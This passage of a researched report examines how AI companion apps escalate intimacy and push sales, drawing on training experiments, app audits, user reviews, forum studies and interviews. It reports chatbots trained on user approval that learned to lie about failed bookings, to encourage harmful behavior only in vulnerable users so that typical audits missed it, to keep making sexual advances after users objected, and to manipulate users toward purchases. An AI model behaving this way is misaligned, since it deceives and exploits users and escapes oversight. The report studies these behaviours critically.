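*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a chatbot on user approval produces harmful behavior that nobody asked for. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. A second language model played the users and gave positive or negative feedback. The researchers trained the chatbot on that feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

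In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use and approved of replies that encouraged it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users to give in. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it for themselves, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement, while the other 98% preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart from their background descriptions. It gave harmful encouragement to the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. Adapting to each user earned the most reward, because treating everyone well would lose reward from the 2%, and encouraging everyone would lose far more from the rest.

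Something similar could happen in a companion app if some lonely or compliant users reward escalating intimacy while others reject it. Auditors who behaved like typical users would then see nothing wrong. Standard tests for toxicity and excessive agreement also missed the problem in the version with 2% gameable users.

Adding safety examples did little to fix this, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and turned to another form of deception, talking users out of the trip.

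The experiments involved no real users, companions or sexual content. Most of the background descriptions for gameable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent, although the effect survived without such hints. The conversations were also very short. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence about individual replies than about a chatbot that cultivates an attachment over months.

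Training on real users' reactions can also push a chatbot toward ending conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to earn "love" reactions. The most strongly trained version said goodbye in 2.8% of messages, compared with 0.72% originally, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. It learned to close conversations because users tended to give "love" reactions at the end of a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Sometimes it answered gibberish with a farewell.

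Nie and colleagues saw the same bias in thumbs-up reactions, which often followed flattery or a "good night". Partly because of this, they decided against using such signals directly in reinforcement learning. A company that trained on such reactions might unintentionally produce a companion that says good night too readily. Training on continued conversation could, also unintentionally, produce one that tries to keep users from leaving.

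Optimizing for user signals can produce chatbot behavior that developers never requested, and how the behavior changes depends heavily on the signal. It is only an inference that Chai's signal favored sexual or needy replies, because Irvine and colleagues did not count such replies before and after selection, and none of the response characteristics that Meta tracked measures flirtation. Chai released models, code and anonymized conversations with the 2023 paper, so an outsider could test the inference by writing flirtatious versions of a thousand neutral replies and checking whether the reward model scores them higher than the originals.

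### Personas that users write

Another customer may have decided how a romantic companion behaves. On Chai, users write a character's prompt, choose its name and picture, and share it with others. Beauchamp said that letting users create characters revealed "romantic archetypes" he hadn't known existed and a large demand for characters to argue with. Earlier, he had tried to guess what people wanted and offered them news and recipes, without success. The first popular bot was a therapist his sister had built, which about 20 people used for an average of 20 minutes each.

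Training can make these prompts more effective. Meta worked to make its characters follow their written descriptions, and the share of replies that broke character instructions in its tests fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Violations included using the wrong tone and refusing to discuss acceptable topics. A model that stays in character is better for someone who wants a gentle friend, but it will also keep up a jealous or clinging persona for longer if the safety filters allow it.

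This makes it hard to tell from a transcript who is responsible. The user may have written the jealous boyfriend character, but the company decides which characters to recommend and trains the model that plays them. Beauchamp compares Chai to YouTube, where a recommendation system learns from the audience and shows creators what works. If romantic characters keep people chatting longest, creators have an incentive to write more of them.

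### Training on payments

No known public document shows a companion-app company training its chatbot on payments rather than on engagement. Chai's 2023 labels came from continued conversation, requests for new replies and star ratings, and its later announcements refer to preferences and retention. None of the five user signals in Meta's paper is a purchase.

Chai's leaders present revenue as the result of a good product. Beauchamp told Latent Space that "you can't cheat consumers" because they can easily switch apps. At the time, Chai had about 1.4 million daily users and more than $22 million in revenue. PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a company press release from July, puts annual recurring revenue at $100 million. It also quotes Beauchamp calling the latest version the safest yet, but the company had an obvious interest in saying so while Apple was reviewing the app.

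Purchases would be harder to train on because few users ever pay, so most conversations would contain no positive example, and a subscription may come days after the message that led to it. But a company could use nearly the same method. It could label replies that came shortly before a purchase as 1, and R would become P(purchase | reply, history). The reward model would then learn directly which messages, including teasers, lead to subscriptions.

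A company can also let revenue shape its chatbot without training on payments, by testing several models on live users and keeping the one whose users spend the most. Beauchamp said that when Chai tried adding voice, it checked monetization as well as retention and engagement, saw little effect and dropped the feature. That test didn't concern how the chatbot writes, but it shows that Chai can measure how an experiment affects sales. Beauchamp also said that app stores consider both retention and spending when they rank apps, which gives developers another reason to watch spending.

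Payment may have indirectly affected Chai's 2023 labels. Users without a subscription could send at most 70 messages a day, and the paper's chart of conversation lengths has a spike at exactly 70. Unless Chai removed those chats, the final replies before the limit got a 0 even when the user wanted to go on. Subscribers had no such limit, so their conversations could run longer and supply more 1s, and the reward model may have learned somewhat more from them.

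## What researchers found when they walked through the apps

Only the companies can see which message came just before a purchase, but outsiders can install an app, follow a script, pay for a subscription and record every screen. Researchers call this a walk-through. The most detailed walk-through of companion apps is the audit by Rauh and colleagues, who used Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. All five pressed the tester to spend money, but three-quarters of the sexual content was in Linky and none was in Replika.

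### How the audit worked

The researchers listed more than 130 companion apps, looked for those that simulate relationships and let users customize a character, and chose the five with the most users. One person then took each app through three rounds on a factory-reset Android phone:

1. Open an account and create one character.
2. Without paying, go through the menus and settings, send a few messages and try features such as memory, voice and image generation.
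3. Buy a little in-app currency and then a subscription, use what it unlocks, and follow the steps for canceling.

The tester also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted any notifications and then sent another message.

The whole team annotated the first-round recordings and then revised its questions. In later rounds, two researchers annotated each app independently and then met to match their notes. The team used a second annotator to catch what the first had missed, and the two did not have to agree. The counts therefore roughly reflect everything the pair found objectionable, and another team might not reproduce them exactly.

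### What the annotators counted

The audit recorded 276 dark patterns. Of these, 87 concerned the information an app gave and 100 concerned the way it presented the user's choices. The other 89 came from an open question about anything else that seemed manipulative.

| App | Information | Choices | Other | All dark patterns | Erotic or objectifying content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 | 0 |
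| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 | 24 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 | 2 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 | 4 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 | 2 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 | 32 |

Only 7 of the 87 were plainly false statements, while 28 involved missing information and 26 involved unclear information. For example, some subscription tiers did not specify how many images a subscriber could generate. Of the 100 problems with choices, 53 involved lopsided presentation, typically a large "subscribe" button and a small "X" for declining. Annotators found 15 problems on subscription pages and another 20 in the apps' own ads for subscriptions. Linky put its daily reward of free currency on the subscription screen, so users collecting it were likely to see the paid plans too.

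These totals are a poor basis for ranking the apps. Annotators have more to find in an app with more screens, and a confusing label counts as much as a false claim about what a subscriber will get. But the totals show that an app can apply heavy sales pressure without sexual content, since Replika had the most dark patterns and no erotic content.

AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a later policy brief from the research group behind the audit, draws a stronger conclusion from the same data. It argues that using designs with a known manipulative effect is "a sufficient indicator of the designer's intent". That goes too far, because small close buttons are common on subscription screens and a developer could copy one without thinking about its effect. The audit's definition of a dark pattern does not include intent, and the brief concedes that it is difficult to confirm how far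 these designs manipulate people.

### The findings closest to an intimacy paywall

The audit did not count intimacy paywalls, because its annotation form had no question about whether a romantic exchange had led to a payment screen. Several of its findings are closely related, however.

Characters in all five apps claimed a connection with the tester very early. They often expressed vulnerability and longing from the start of the conversation, so the familiarity that normally comes before an offer did not need weeks to develop.

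HiWaifu and Nomi made some subscription-only features look usable until the tester tapped them. HiWaifu also listed features as free, but the small print set a limit, after which the user had to pay.

Paradot showed the tester a message that the character was forming memories. When the tester tapped to see them, a pitch to upgrade came up first. This works like a blurred photo, but the lure was what the companion had supposedly noticed about the user rather than anything sexual.

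In Replika, the companion's avatar stood in the background of the subscription screens and reacted happily when the user bought something for it. Declining a subscription with the companion on screen may feel unkind, but the researchers didn't test how people responded.

Linky, Paradot and Replika unlock more "intimacy" at higher relationship levels, but the tester did not use the apps long enough to explore those levels. The audit therefore can't show what this "intimacy" consisted of, or whether it led to further charges.

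The annotators disagreed about whether locking features behind a level is manipulative or just ordinary game design, and about whether a character's thank-you message after a purchase should count. In the open category, they disagreed about 11 of the 89 entries (12%), about twice the rate for the other two categories.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) defines relationship-based deceptive patterns as interface designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users serve the product's interests rather than their own. Replika's avatar on the subscription screen plausibly fits this definition, but a small "X" does not. As with dark patterns in general, the hardest thing to show is that the user ended up worse off.

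### Linky and Replika compared

Linky received 24 of the 32 annotations for erotic or objectifying content. Most were for sexualized images of women, and some were for explicit messages. The app sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off.

Linky also lets users chat with one another, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether a person or an AI character had written an explicit message. Some of what looks like chatbots escalating intimacy may therefore have come from people. Linky is still responsible for promoting these messages through notifications and the chat list, whoever wrote them. Rauh and colleagues interpret the erotic content mainly as a way to increase engagement. They do not report that opening one of the messages led to a payment screen.

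Replika's zero result is informative because the category included revealing clothing as well as explicit material, and the tester used the app both before and after subscribing. In the older app reviews that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, users complained of sexual photos they had never asked for. Anyone who uses Replika's conduct in 2022 to describe the app today needs to explain why this audit found nothing similar.

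The tester made only the minimum or default changes to each character, so the result is weak evidence about accounts set to a romantic partner and doesn't show that Replika has stopped selling romance. Replika's help page still listed unblurred photos as a paid benefit in August 2026. Most likely, by late 2025 the app had become much less sexual for new users on default settings but still sold romance to people who chose it.

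App reviews support the contrast. Rauh and colleagues collected 13,984 Google Play reviews of the five apps, posted between April 2025 and April 2026. For each type of behavior, they wrote a short description, used software to find the 20 reviews of each app that most resembled it, and counted how many of them described the behavior. For stereotypes and erotica, 12 of Linky's 20 reviews were relevant (nine critical and three favorable), compared with one of Replika's 20.

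This method can't show how common a complaint is, because the researchers read only the closest matches. But it covers many users' experiences, not only the single tester's. One reviewer called Linky "by far the most predatory AI app". Complaints about payment were harder to find, partly because reviewers don't use terms like "choice architecture". Still, a Replika user objected that "you don't even get to see what's available" before subscribing, and a Nomi user reported paying but not getting the subscription features.

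### What the audit could not test

The audit covered the first days of use, when users have barely begun to form a real attachment. It would not include an offer timed for the third month.

The tester had also registered as male and asked to chat with female characters. These settings can't explain all the erotic content, because some appeared before the tester had stated any preference. But a woman or a gay man might have seen something quite different.

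Rauh and colleagues also did not test the language models systematically. They recorded one clear candidate for intimacy escalation, in which a chatbot teased the user and made the encounter more sensual although the user had been talking about something else. The annotators could not agree whether this was a tactic to increase engagement or acceptable behavior for a character that a user had set to be flirty. When the tester said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character begged them to stay, while HiWaifu's walked away. These were single messages, and an audit of 1,200 farewells provides better evidence of how chatbots respond when users leave.

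Measuring how often a chatbot makes advances would take many conversations under controlled conditions. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) shows how researchers could do this. Simulated users with set personas talked to Replika in high-risk scenarios, producing 1,674 dialogues, and a language model labeled the harmful replies.

These findings date from November 2025, a year ago, so some details will have changed. Rauh and colleagues made 171 annotations about the apps' human-like presentation, more than a third of them about characters that seemed to have feelings or other inner states. That presentation seems to have lasted. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked a Nomi chatbot in November 2026 whether it was human, and it answered, "I definitely think I'm human."

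### A wider sample of 30 apps

*Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) covered more apps in less depth. The researchers identified 489 companion apps in Apple's and Google's stores and walked through 30 in December 2025. Ten were the most reviewed, ten were drawn at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from all the others. In each app, a researcher sent nine fixed messages taken from real chatbot conversations, including "Tell me something sexy". The researchers bought no subscriptions, so they relied on what the apps advertised about paid features.

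Users could pay for better chat, such as unlimited messages, in 19 of the 30 apps. Only five offered explicitly "spicy" or "NSFW" chats. Of the 25 apps that could generate images or video, five sold or allowed sexual versions.

Three of the five apps with "spicy" chats came from the group of less-reviewed apps, two from the ten most reviewed and none from the middle group. These numbers are too small to establish a difference between the groups, but an audit of five popular apps could easily miss explicit selling among obscure ones. Obscure apps matter less for revenue because so much of the money goes to the top tenth of companion apps.

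Levels were more common among popular apps. Brigham and colleagues found them in seven of the ten most reviewed apps but in five of the other 20. This fits with Rauh and colleagues, who found them in three of five apps. Higher levels sometimes unlocked features such as asking the companion for photos.

Affection and selling overlapped most clearly in EVA AI Girlfriend, which presented ads for its premium subscription as if they came from the companion. Replika was less direct; Rauh and colleagues found the companion's image on its subscription screens.

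Only one app, CHAI, sent a sexually explicit message during the scripted chats. On an iPhone, the message came right after the researcher typed "Hi" to a companion that had no sexual attributes. The researchers inferred that it was explicit because the app required confirmation of age before showing it. On Android, the same thing happened after the researcher asked for something sexy. The iPhone case is good evidence that a free account could receive an unrequested advance, but the app put the message behind an age check rather than a paywall.

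That test may no longer be repeatable in the same form. In March 2026, Australia's regulator, eSafety, reported that Chai had restricted free access to its companions and now required a subscription. Under those rules, a new user would reach the paywall before a companion could make any advance.

Both audits covered Replika and Linky. The findings on Replika agree, since its chatbot sent nothing explicit even when the researcher asked for something sexy. But Brigham and colleagues saw the slogan "With your AI girlfriend, you'll always have someone to talk to", so the company was still marketing romance.

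Rauh and colleagues recorded explicit messages on Linky, while Brigham and colleagues saw none in their scripted chat. The results probably differ because the messages in the first audit arrived through notifications and from unknown senders in the chat list, not as replies to a script. A test limited to a chatbot's replies can therefore miss much of what an app sends its users.

Brigham and colleagues are more cautious. They call the levels and rewards "potential" dark patterns, want research on how users experience them, and note that sexual interactions with companions can be positive for adults. The Dutch privacy regulator analyzed nine companion and therapy chatbots and warned that they can be addictive because they contain technology to keep users online, according to Dutch News' *Companion, therapy chatbots can be "addictive and damaging"* (2025).

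### Theories of commodified intimacy

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) theorize that such designs recur because a company earns more as users become more dependent, and so can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. They call this the "engagement-wellbeing paradox". They also describe how a freemium app deepens the user's attachment and then sells add-ons such as romantic content or a better personality, a pattern they call emotional upselling loops. They argue that subscription tiers let people buy escalating levels of intimacy.

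The walk-throughs support part of Muldoon and Parke's argument. Paradot told users that paying would make the companion "smarter, more emotionally aware", which is close to selling a better relationship by the month. But Muldoon and Parke also argue that companies deliberately deepen attachment to generate revenue. Researchers walking through an app can see the affectionate messages and the paid offers, but not whether the company planned to use one to sell the other. Muldoon and Parke acknowledge that these dynamics don't affect every user.

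Their best example of an intimacy paywall comes from users' accounts in a separate book by Muldoon. Companions sent unrequested voice messages that users had to pay to hear, with the text "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time". Neither walk-through describes anything so direct, perhaps because such messages are rare or arrive only after longer use than either walk-through allowed.

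The theory explains revenue less well. Muldoon and Parke write that companion services earn most of their revenue from subscriptions and that advertising is not yet a primary source. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) similarly argues that many platforms charge users directly and use their intimate disclosures to improve the model, which then draws out more disclosures. Talkie is an exception, since it earned more from advertisers than from its users. HiWaifu, which shows a video ad before every chat, may be another.

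## What users report in reviews, forums and diaries

Users have described chatbots making advances that led to a payment screen, mostly in app reviews. Their accounts are the most direct public evidence that this happened on Replika, but they can't show how many people it happened to.

### How 154,315 reviews became 800

Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the US version of the Google Play Store, posted between September 2017 and October 2023. They were looking for complaints about sexual harassment by the chatbot, and narrowed the reviews down in four steps:

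1. They removed 51,730 reviews that were shorter than six tokens (words or word pieces) or longer than 68. The short ones lacked context and the long ones cost more to process.
2. A program that classifies the tone of a text picked out 35,105 negative reviews from the rest.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about unwanted sexual behavior that left the user feeling offended, humiliated or intimidated.
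4. Human annotators read the flagged reviews and rejected 240 of them, which left 800.

The model was wrong about 23% of the reviews it flagged, but the last step removed those errors. Missed complaints are a bigger problem, because the researchers don't describe checking the 34,065 negative reviews that the model did not flag. If just 1% of those were complaints about harassment, the total would rise by 341, or more than 40%.

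A trial on 500 reviews is somewhat reassuring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two human annotators scored 0.99 with each other, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.80 with them. GPT-4 scored 0.84 but cost too much to use on the full set. These scores don't show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to flag too many reviews or too few.

The first two steps also shaped the result. The researchers removed long reviews, which are the most likely to explain what happened in what order. The tone filter would have dropped positive reviews from users who mentioned the flirting and liked it.

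### What the complaints describe

The researchers labeled each of the 800 reviews by the kind of incident it described. Some reviews got more than one label.

| What the review described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, sent or requested by the chatbot | 106 | 13.2% |
| Romantic or sexual content used to sell | 93 | 11.6% |
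| Failure of safeguards, such as downvotes or the "friend" setting | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing roleplay | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

The 93 reviews in the third row are the ones that bear most directly on intimacy paywalls. As Namvarpour and colleagues describe them, the chatbot began a romantic or sexual conversation and the app then offered a premium subscription to continue it, even to users with no interest in romance. One reviewer reported a prompt to view blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message, because the companion had "missed" them. Another was offered a $110 subscription before the chatbot had even said hello. (The researchers reworded the reviews they quote so that nobody could find the writers through a search engine.)

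In these two accounts, the offer came before the user could have formed any attachment. That weakens the charge that the company exploits attachment, but not the complaint that users never asked for the advance.

The count of 93 is approximate. The label's definition is "misleading marketing strategies aiming to entice users inappropriately", which is broader than an advance followed by an offer. One of the paper's examples is a reviewer who objects to paying $100 for sexual conversation with an AI and doesn't mention an advance. But some of the 317 vague reviews may come from people who saw an offer and didn't mention it. The 93 reviews are 19% of the 483 that had enough detail to classify.

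There is also no count of blurred images. The 106 reviews about photos include cases in which the chatbot asked for the user's own picture. The table has 880 labels for 800 reviews, so at most 80 reviews could have been labeled for both unwanted photos and selling. Complaints about photos were especially common for version 10.5 of the app and in the months before February 2023.

Some reviewers ran into the paywall when they raised sexual topics themselves. The app appeared to detect sexual words and reserve such conversations for subscribers, even though the chatbot could make advances to free users. One free user could not even mention a problem that was "somewhat sexual".

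People who pay for romance have not agreed to everything the chatbot might do. One reviewer paid $5 to unlock the romantic partner setting and then found the roleplay too aggressive.

### Why 93 reviews don't give a rate

The same 93 reviews can look like a large share or a tiny one:

| Compared with | Number of reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment complaints | 800 | 11.6% |
| Negative reviews analyzed | 35,105 | 0.26% |
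| All reviews collected | 154,315 | 0.06% |

The researchers counted reviews, so these percentages don't measure the share of users who met an intimacy paywall. Most people who close an unwanted offer probably never write a review. People who saw a blurred picture, paid and were satisfied are also missing from the 93.

The date range also lowers the percentages, because the reviews go back to 2017 and Replika avatars could not send selfies until about September 2022. Counting only reviews from months when the feature existed could give a much higher share, but readers cannot calculate it from the paper, which gives no monthly figures for complaints about selling.

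Anger has the opposite effect, because people who feel cheated have more reason to write a review than people who weren't bothered. The 93 reviews would represent 930 people if one in ten users who resented such an offer complained about it on Google Play, and 93,000 if only one in 1,000 did. Replika had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024, and we can't tell from the reviews which of these guesses is closer.

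A Mirror article from early 2023, available through the AI Incident Database, described Replika's reviews in Apple's App Store as mainly positive, alongside a dozen one-star ratings from people who said the app was hitting on them.

In the 93 reviews, dozens of people described much the same thing, and Replika's help page lists unblurred photos among the benefits of a subscription. So it is very unlikely that they all misunderstood an ordinary advertisement.

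### The rise in complaints in late 2022

Complaints about sexual harassment were always a small share of Replika's reviews. The monthly share ranged from 0% to 2.97%, and the average over the whole period was about 0.5%. In a month with an average number of reviews, 2.97% would be about 62 complaints.

The paper dates this peak to December 2023 in one place, which can't be right because the data end in October 2023. A later passage gives December 2022 for the highest share. That date also fits the statement that the peak came just before the press took notice, since OECD's *Replika AI Companion App Accused of Unsolicited Sexual Advances and Harassment* (2023) is dated January 10.

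Namvarpour and colleagues compared the complaints with a timeline of changes to the app, which they compiled from company statements, news reports and an update log kept by users.

| Date | Change to Replika |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Starts generating replies with GPT-2 |
| June 2020 | Gets early access to GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model |
| About January 2021 | Stops using GPT-3 |
| By August 2021 | Uses its own version of GPT-2, adjusted with user feedback |
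| About September 2022 | Avatars can send selfies, with erotic ones limited to female avatars |
| December 2022 | Male avatars can send erotic selfies too |
| February 2023 | Luka restricts erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority intervenes |

Complaints surged around the time selfies were introduced, peaked when erotic selfies became available for male avatars and fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual features. The fall is stronger evidence that these features contributed to complaints than the rise alone, because many things that grow with an app, such as its number of users, would not have dropped at the same moment. The press coverage can't explain the peak because it came afterwards. The selfie feature probably added to the complaints.

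Luka was also running sexual advertisements in late 2022. Futurism noticed that many of the one-star reviews in Apple's store came from a single month and suggested that they might coincide with the increase in advertising. The ads could have attracted new users who expected something different from the app, or changed how existing users interpreted an ambiguous message. Complaints about sexual behavior also go back to Replika's launch in 2017, long before its avatars could send selfies.

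Namvarpour and colleagues also suggest that Luka's own model was less constrained than GPT-3 and may have contributed to an earlier rise. Experiments on training with user feedback make this plausible, but dates alone can't separate the new model's effect from that of everything else that happened that year.

Erotic selfies were released in stages, so someone with the review data could test whether they caused the complaints. If they did, reviews that call the companion "she" should have risen in September, and those that say "he" should have risen in December. Many reviews use one pronoun or the other.

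Even a clear result would not settle the question of payment, because the monthly figures cover all harassment complaints, not only those about selling. Namvarpour told Live Science that a system "optimized for revenue, not user wellbeing" can lead to harm (*Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims*). That may be true of Replika, but user reviews don't show what Luka optimized for.

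### Conversations posted on Reddit

For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues downloaded six years of posts, up to March 2023, from Reddit's main Replika forum. They extracted the text of 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users had posted as screenshots. Unlike reviews, which describe a conversation after the fact, screenshots preserve some of the actual words.

Two researchers read 2,000 excerpts and listed 13 harmful behaviors in six categories: harassment and violence, breaches of relationship norms, misinformation, verbal abuse and hate, substance abuse and self-harm, and privacy violations. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labeled the rest. Together, they labeled 29.3% of all the excerpts as containing a harmful behavior. The researchers had found harm in only 22.7% of the excerpts they read, so GPT-4o probably labeled some harmless excerpts as harmful.

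Sexual misconduct was the most common behavior apart from misinformation, with 1,678 excerpts, or 4.7% of the total. It covered advances that a user had refused or objected to, sexual conversations involving minors, and remarks that made light of unethical sexual practices. Its share was about nine times that of harassment complaints among all the Google Play reviews. The definitions differ somewhat, but most of the gap probably reflects what people choose to post. Forum members share what is shocking, funny or touching, and some provoked Replika to see what it would do, with one popular challenge being to hand it an imaginary weapon.

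The paper counts sales pitches as "manipulation", a label applied to 365 excerpts, or 1% of the total. The label also covers emotional blackmail, deception and gaslighting, so the number of sales pitches must be smaller. These figures don't support the paper's claim that Replika "frequently" used manipulative tactics for commercial benefit, such as prompting users to buy outfits, subscribe or move to a more advanced relationship tier.

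The example given for manipulation is also ambiguous. A user tells Replika that they changed its outfit but didn't have enough coins for a necklace. Replika asks for a necklace, and the user promises to try. This could be a sales tactic, but the language model might also just be continuing a subject the user raised.

The method may have missed intimacy paywalls because the researchers collected text from chat bubbles and used its position on the screen to decide who had written it. A subscription pop-up is not a chat message, and a blurred photo may contain no words. The researchers discarded 4,853 images that had no usable text. The low count for selling is therefore weak evidence that paywalls were rare.

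The paper's most useful distinctions for judging intimacy escalation are who started the harmful behavior and whether the chatbot took part in it directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues call a chatbot a "perpetrator" if it starts the behavior and carries it out itself, and an "instigator" if it starts by encouraging the user to do something. If the user starts, the chatbot is a "facilitator" when it joins in or helps, and an "enabler" when it only approves or fails to object. Replika would be a perpetrator if it made an unprompted advance, but not if the user started the scene. The paper gives no totals for the four roles, and a short screenshot may leave out the message that began the scene.

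### Sixteen young adults and their chat histories

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot when they were between 18 and 25. Most of the relationships had lasted more than three months, and ten were still going on.

Thirteen participants also filled in a diary with 13 prompts, each about a particular kind of moment, such as a bedtime conversation. They had a week to search their old chats and paste in screenshots they were willing to share. The diary was therefore mainly a selection of past chats rather than a daily record, but it let the researchers see what the chatbots had written, sometimes months into a relationship.

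Participants said that their companions often tried to intensify the relationship. One woman's chatbot finished an essay by thanking "my human partner" and then asked if she would be willing, and their romance began. A man whose relationship with his companion was not yet romantic set up a scene in which they slept in separate rooms, but the chatbot wrote that it was in his bed.

The woman used Claude and Gemini, and the man used ChatGPT, all of which are general assistants rather than dedicated companion apps. In all, six of the 16 participants had their relationship with a general assistant. Neither the woman nor the man described being charged for romance, so a chatbot can escalate intimacy even when nobody is selling it. A companion app's advances alone therefore do not prove a sales motive.

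Two women described unwanted sexual content. One said that her companion on Maoxiang, a Chinese app, turned every topic into something sexual. When she objected, it told her that their relationship had "already reached that stage". The other was roleplaying a dinner on Character.AI when the chatbot became suggestive. She told it to stop, and it apologized and then started again. Another user had written the character, so the company may not have been the only source of its behavior. Both accounts resemble the most common specific complaint in the Replika reviews, that the chatbot continued after users objected.

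Only one quoted participant connected a companion's behavior to a charge. She used an app called BIMOBIMO, which had an ordinary daily cap on free messages. Her AI boyfriend would pick a quarrel and block her, and she would reach the cap sooner because she used up her messages trying to win him back. "Then you have to pay for more," she said.

Chen and Hiniker developed their concept of relationship-based deceptive patterns from accounts like these. Such patterns exploit the wish to look after a relationship, whereas many older dark patterns exploit errors in judgment, such as misreading a price. Simple versions existed before modern chatbots, including "confirmshaming", in which a message implies that declining would disappoint someone.

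The quarrel on BIMOBIMO is a plausible example of a sales tactic, because the user paid to repair the relationship. But one user's report can't show whether the app was designed to produce quarrels for that purpose. The case would be much stronger if free accounts had more quarrels than paid ones, especially near the daily limit.

Chen and Hiniker interpret the chatbots' behavior in light of the companies' need for profit, and argue that the platforms are "well-positioned to exploit" people's relational needs. This is an inference, because they had no access to the companies' instructions, training data or sales records. They also don't report how many participants spent money after an emotional appeal. The study establishes in some detail that these experiences happen, but a sample of 16 volunteers can't show how common they are. A few had already written publicly about their relationships,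 and others may have held back their most embarrassing conversations.

### Complaints of too much intimacy and too little

Some people in the same study wanted more sexual content than their app allowed. One man moved to Kindroid because it could create explicit images, which he couldn't get from Replika or Nomi. Another participant valued a companion that seemed to share his experience of autism, and said it helped his mental health enough to be worth the $40 he paid.

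Two Replika users told New York Magazine that sex with their chatbots was the best they had ever had. One, who said she had been sexually abused, credited her companion with freeing her from a lifetime of toxic relationships. She left her boyfriend within two months of downloading the app and considered this a happy outcome, though people worried about dependence might disagree.

Romantic use is also common in private chats. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analyzed chats that users donated to researchers and found romantic or intimate roleplay in 68% of sessions. This figure doesn't show who started the roleplay or whether anyone paid, and people who donate their chats may differ from those who don't. But such a large share would be hard to explain if most of the romance were unwanted.

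People who want sexual content from a chatbot can still be harmed by it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) examined posts by people who felt unable to stop using chatbots. Some had become hooked on sexual conversations because they felt wanted or could explore things they feared other people would condemn. They kept coming back partly because they could get exactly the scene they asked for. A company could profit from such users even if its chatbot never made unwanted advances.

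The findings of forum studies vary widely depending on which posts they include. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) examined 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people disclosed a romantic or sexual relationship with a chatbot. Only 6% of the posts were mainly about the relationship itself, while 31% were mainly about technical problems, 26% about company rules and content filters, and 20% about risky or unwanted chatbot behavior.

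*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), by contrast, covered 1,506 posts from a forum for people with AI partners, and 71% of them mentioned no harm. Another 9.5% described emotional dependency or addiction. Neither the 6% nor the 71% measures satisfaction. People often visit a general forum because something has broken, while members of a group that celebrates AI partners have reason to share good news. Some people who have been harmed may also leave it out of their posts because they don't see it as harm or don't want to discuss it.

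*Technically Love* and the Replika review study selected their material in nearly opposite ways, and each left out many people whose experience would balance its findings. *Technically Love* included only posts with phrases such as "my AI partner", which would exclude most people who wanted only a friend but received advances from the chatbot. The Replika study, by Namvarpour and colleagues, kept only complaints, which excluded people who liked the advances.

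Chang and colleagues found many reports of unsolicited advances or abrupt moves into explicit content, even among people who described themselves as romantic or sexual users. Others complained that their companion had become less responsive. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman and Andreou, 2026) found the same division among Character.AI users, with some objecting to too much sexual content and others to too little. Making an app more or less sexual for everyone would satisfy one group at the expense of the other, so it matters whether users can set the level themselves and whether the chatbot follows their setting.

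Users in Chang and colleagues' sample often asked whether a premium plan would restore romantic or sexual features that an update or filter had removed. Many who subscribed were disappointed to find that it didn't. They complained that they had paid and still couldn't have intimacy, not that the app had charged for it. Many Replika subscribers had the same complaint when Luka removed erotic roleplay in 2023.

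## What happened when sexual content was withdrawn

Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika in February 2023 and restored it for existing users seven weeks later. Because the change reached everyone at about the same time, researchers could compare what users wrote before and after. Some users were clearly very attached to their companions and wanted the old versions back. Their posts can't show how many of Replika's roughly two million users felt that way, or whether Luka lost money.

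### Seven weeks in early 2023

Users began to worry in January, when some conversations seemed to run into new filters. The blogger giovanh (2023), a harsh critic of the company, quotes founder Eugenia Kuyda's reply to people who asked whether romance was at risk: "It's an upgrade - we're not taking anything away!"

In early February, chatbots that had joined in sexual scenes started refusing, often with a scripted line such as "let's change the subject". PC Gamer found no official notice of the change. According to Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'*, the administrator of a Facebook group for Replika users then announced that erotic roleplay was "dead" and attributed the news to Luka. On February 12, Kuyda confirmed that the filters were "here to stay".

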